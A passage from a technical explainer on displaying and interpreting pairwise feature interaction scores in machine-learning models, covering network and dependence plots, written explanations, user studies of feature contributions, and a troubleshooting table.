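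A network plot draws each feature as a point and each strong pair as a line, whose thickness shows the size of the interaction and whose colour shows its sign. The plot makes it easy to see when one feature is involved in most of the interactions. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, it shows two lines meeting at x₂, which iShap's merged groups hide. But a triangle of lines can mean either three separate pairs or a single three-way effect. Merged groups are shorter to report and can include three-way effects.

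A dependence plot shows how the joint effect depends on the features' values, which none of these displays does. *Explainable AI for Trees* splits the plot for systolic blood pressure in its mortality model into two, one showing the interaction with age and the other showing everything else. The heights in the two plots add up to the original contributions. A plot of the pair score for age and sex shows that the gap in predicted risk between men and women is widest at 60. The contributions of sex alone show only that being male always raises the predicted risk.

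Dependence plots need many inputs, and correlated features can make them confusing. Richman and colleagues plot the contribution of driver age and colour the points by bonus-malus level. New drivers start at a level of 100, which falls with every year without an accident, so the colours would change from left to right even without an interaction. The interaction is visible vertically, because among drivers under 40, those with a low level get a lower age contribution than others of the same age.

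A written description may explain a single prediction better than any chart. The pair from the start of this section could be described like this: "The model predicts $42,000. Smoking adds $32,000 at this person's BMI of 34, but would add only $14,000 at a BMI of 24." Anyone can check these numbers by running the model four times. A note below the description should give the score, the removal rule, the output scale, the number of background rows and the result of the test for larger interactions.

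### What is known about readers

There is some evidence that feature contributions help people understand a model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, tested 122 computer science students. Each student saw seven inputs with a model's predictions and had eight minutes to predict four more with pencil and paper. In a second round, the students also saw the contributions and made smaller errors. The difference was statistically significant in every group.

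The contributions always came in the second round, so practice may have helped. To rule this out, some students got a new task while others repeated the same one, but even those with a new task had already practised the format. The tasks were also easy to solve with one number per feature, and none required the students to notice an interaction. In one, the number of times a cricket chirps depended only on the temperature, and the contributions of the other two features were zero.

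*Explainable AI for Trees* also studied contributions. It compared explanations with what people considered fair in 12 scenarios based on simple models, and Shapley values matched the human consensus in all of them. Xu and colleagues' user study of iShap did involve interactions, but it tested merged groups of features. Oh ran no user study but proposes one in which people would predict how the model responds to changes, with and without the labels.

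None of these studies tested a ranked list of pairs, so we don't know whether such a list helps readers. A list of pairs is longer and harder to explain than a list of contributions, and people may ignore it or misread the signs. Until someone tests this, reporting two or three pairs and stating their predictions is safer than showing a full matrix.

### Common problems

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
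|---|---|---|
| The order of the pairs changes with the seed | scores too close for the budget | take more samples near the cut, or report a tie |
| One or two background rows produce most of the score | a rare or impossible combination | inspect the mixed inputs and name the comparison |
| Strong under conditional filling, zero under background filling | dependence between the features | report it as a pattern in the data |
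| Strong under background filling, weak under conditional filling | the model combines the features mainly on unusual inputs | keep it in an audit, with a warning |
| Strong for probabilities, zero for log-odds | conversion of the output | use log-odds, or state the scale |
| Different orders give different contributions after averaging with their reverses | interactions among three or more features | show the pair's dividend next to its SII, or score triples |
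| The score is half of what the four predictions give | software that splits pair scores between two cells | double it |
| A negative score that nobody can interpret | substitution or gating | check what the partner does alone |
| The pair disappears when the model is retrained | noise in the training data | describe only this model, not the world |
| An expected pair is missing | screening or a surrogate dropped it, or the model uses a near-copy | score the pair directly, then try the copy |
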